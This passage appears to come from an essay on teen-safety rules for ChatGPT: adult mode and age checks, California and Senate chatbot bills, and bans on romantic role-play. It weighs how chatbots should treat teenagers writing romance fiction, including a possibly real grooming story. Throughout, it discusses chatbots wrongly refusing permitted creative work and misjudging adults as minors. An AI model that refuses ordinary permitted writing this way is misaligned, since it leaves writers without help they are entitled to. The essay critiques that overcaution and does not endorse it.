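Adult mode could still make ChatGPT harder for some YA authors to use. At present, if ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager misses the extra protections. With adult mode available, the same mistake could give a 14-year-old access to erotica. OpenAI would then have good reason to demand stronger evidence that a user is an adult, and more adults would be placed in the teenage setting until they proved their age.

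### Laws on companion chatbots

Most new rules on companion chatbots concern the chatbot's relationship with its user and have little effect on a story someone is drafting. California passed a package of laws in 2025 that requires companies to direct teenagers to support services and put guardrails on certain topics for them. Curry (2025) reports in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that the package also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI. The reminder could usefully interrupt a long romantic role-play but would hardly disrupt someone editing a chapter.

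California's Senate Bill 1119 would affect young authors more. It was awaiting the governor's signature at the end of August 2026, when O'Leary urged him to sign it. According to her summary, companies would have to determine users' ages, protect young people from self-harm and "sexually exploitative content", and undergo independent audits. A first kiss is not sexually exploitative in any ordinary sense, so the bill as she describes it wouldn't forbid the novel. But more companies would need some form of age check, so more adult authors could be mistaken for minors.

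O'Leary also says that lawmakers wanted to preserve young people's ability to create with AI. The audits could help preserve it if they checked for wrongly refused stories as well as missed dangers. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the bill as balanced, since the company would have to comply with it.

Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) mentions a US Senate bill that would go much further by banning chatbots for minors. If the ban covered all chatbots, a 15-year-old would lose help with writing a love story as well as access to a simulated girlfriend. A ban on romantic role-play with minors would block the simulated girlfriend but still allow help with the story.

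### Teenagers who write about their own lives

The case for barring chatbots from romantic role-play with teenagers is strong, even without much research. Markey cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and notes that researchers have had little time to study the effects. Nobody yet knows how a simulated partner affects a 15-year-old's expectations of a real one. A company can reasonably refuse to provide one while the effects are unknown, especially when it benefits from users who keep coming back. Teenagers lose some entertainment and perhaps some comfort, but they can still read, write and talk about love.

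Role-play that isn't romantic can be useful to a teenager. A girl who is afraid to tell her mother that she is gay might ask a chatbot to play the mother so that she can practise. There is no romance between the two speakers, so a ban on romantic role-play shouldn't apply. A chatbot that treats any mention of a girlfriend as romance would stop her from rehearsing a difficult conversation.

The case for restricting romance to protect teenagers is much weaker for narrated stories than for role-play, because the chatbot isn't playing a romantic partner and teenagers can already borrow books with the same scenes from a library. The worry that a refusal causes shame is also most serious for teenagers. A 15-year-old writing about a girl's first kiss with another girl may have just had one herself, while an adult novelist is more likely to be annoyed than ashamed.

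The argument that friction is good for a writer applies even more to a teenage writer than to a professional, because she is still learning. The chatbot can probably help her most by responding to her own draft, perhaps by asking why her character Carys lies the next morning. Refusing to do this would be hard to defend, because the chatbot would only be discussing a kiss she has already written.

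The difficult case is a story that may not be fiction. Suppose a teenage user writes about a 15-year-old whose 25-year-old boyfriend wants her to keep the relationship secret. The user may have invented it, or she may be describing her own life in the only way she can. The chatbot shouldn't help her turn the man into a romantic hero. It could take her narrator's feelings seriously and then tell her, outside the story, where someone in that situation can get help. Giving the advice through a character instead would spoil her story, and she could easily dismiss the advice as part of the plot.

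OpenAI lets parents receive notifications in high-risk situations, and Altman said the company would try to contact parents if a teenager was having suicidal thoughts. If a system mistook Carys's despair for her author's, it could alert the parents of a girl who has not told them she is gay, and they might ask to see her writing. The chatbot could first ask whether she is writing about herself, but a girl in real danger might say it is only a story.
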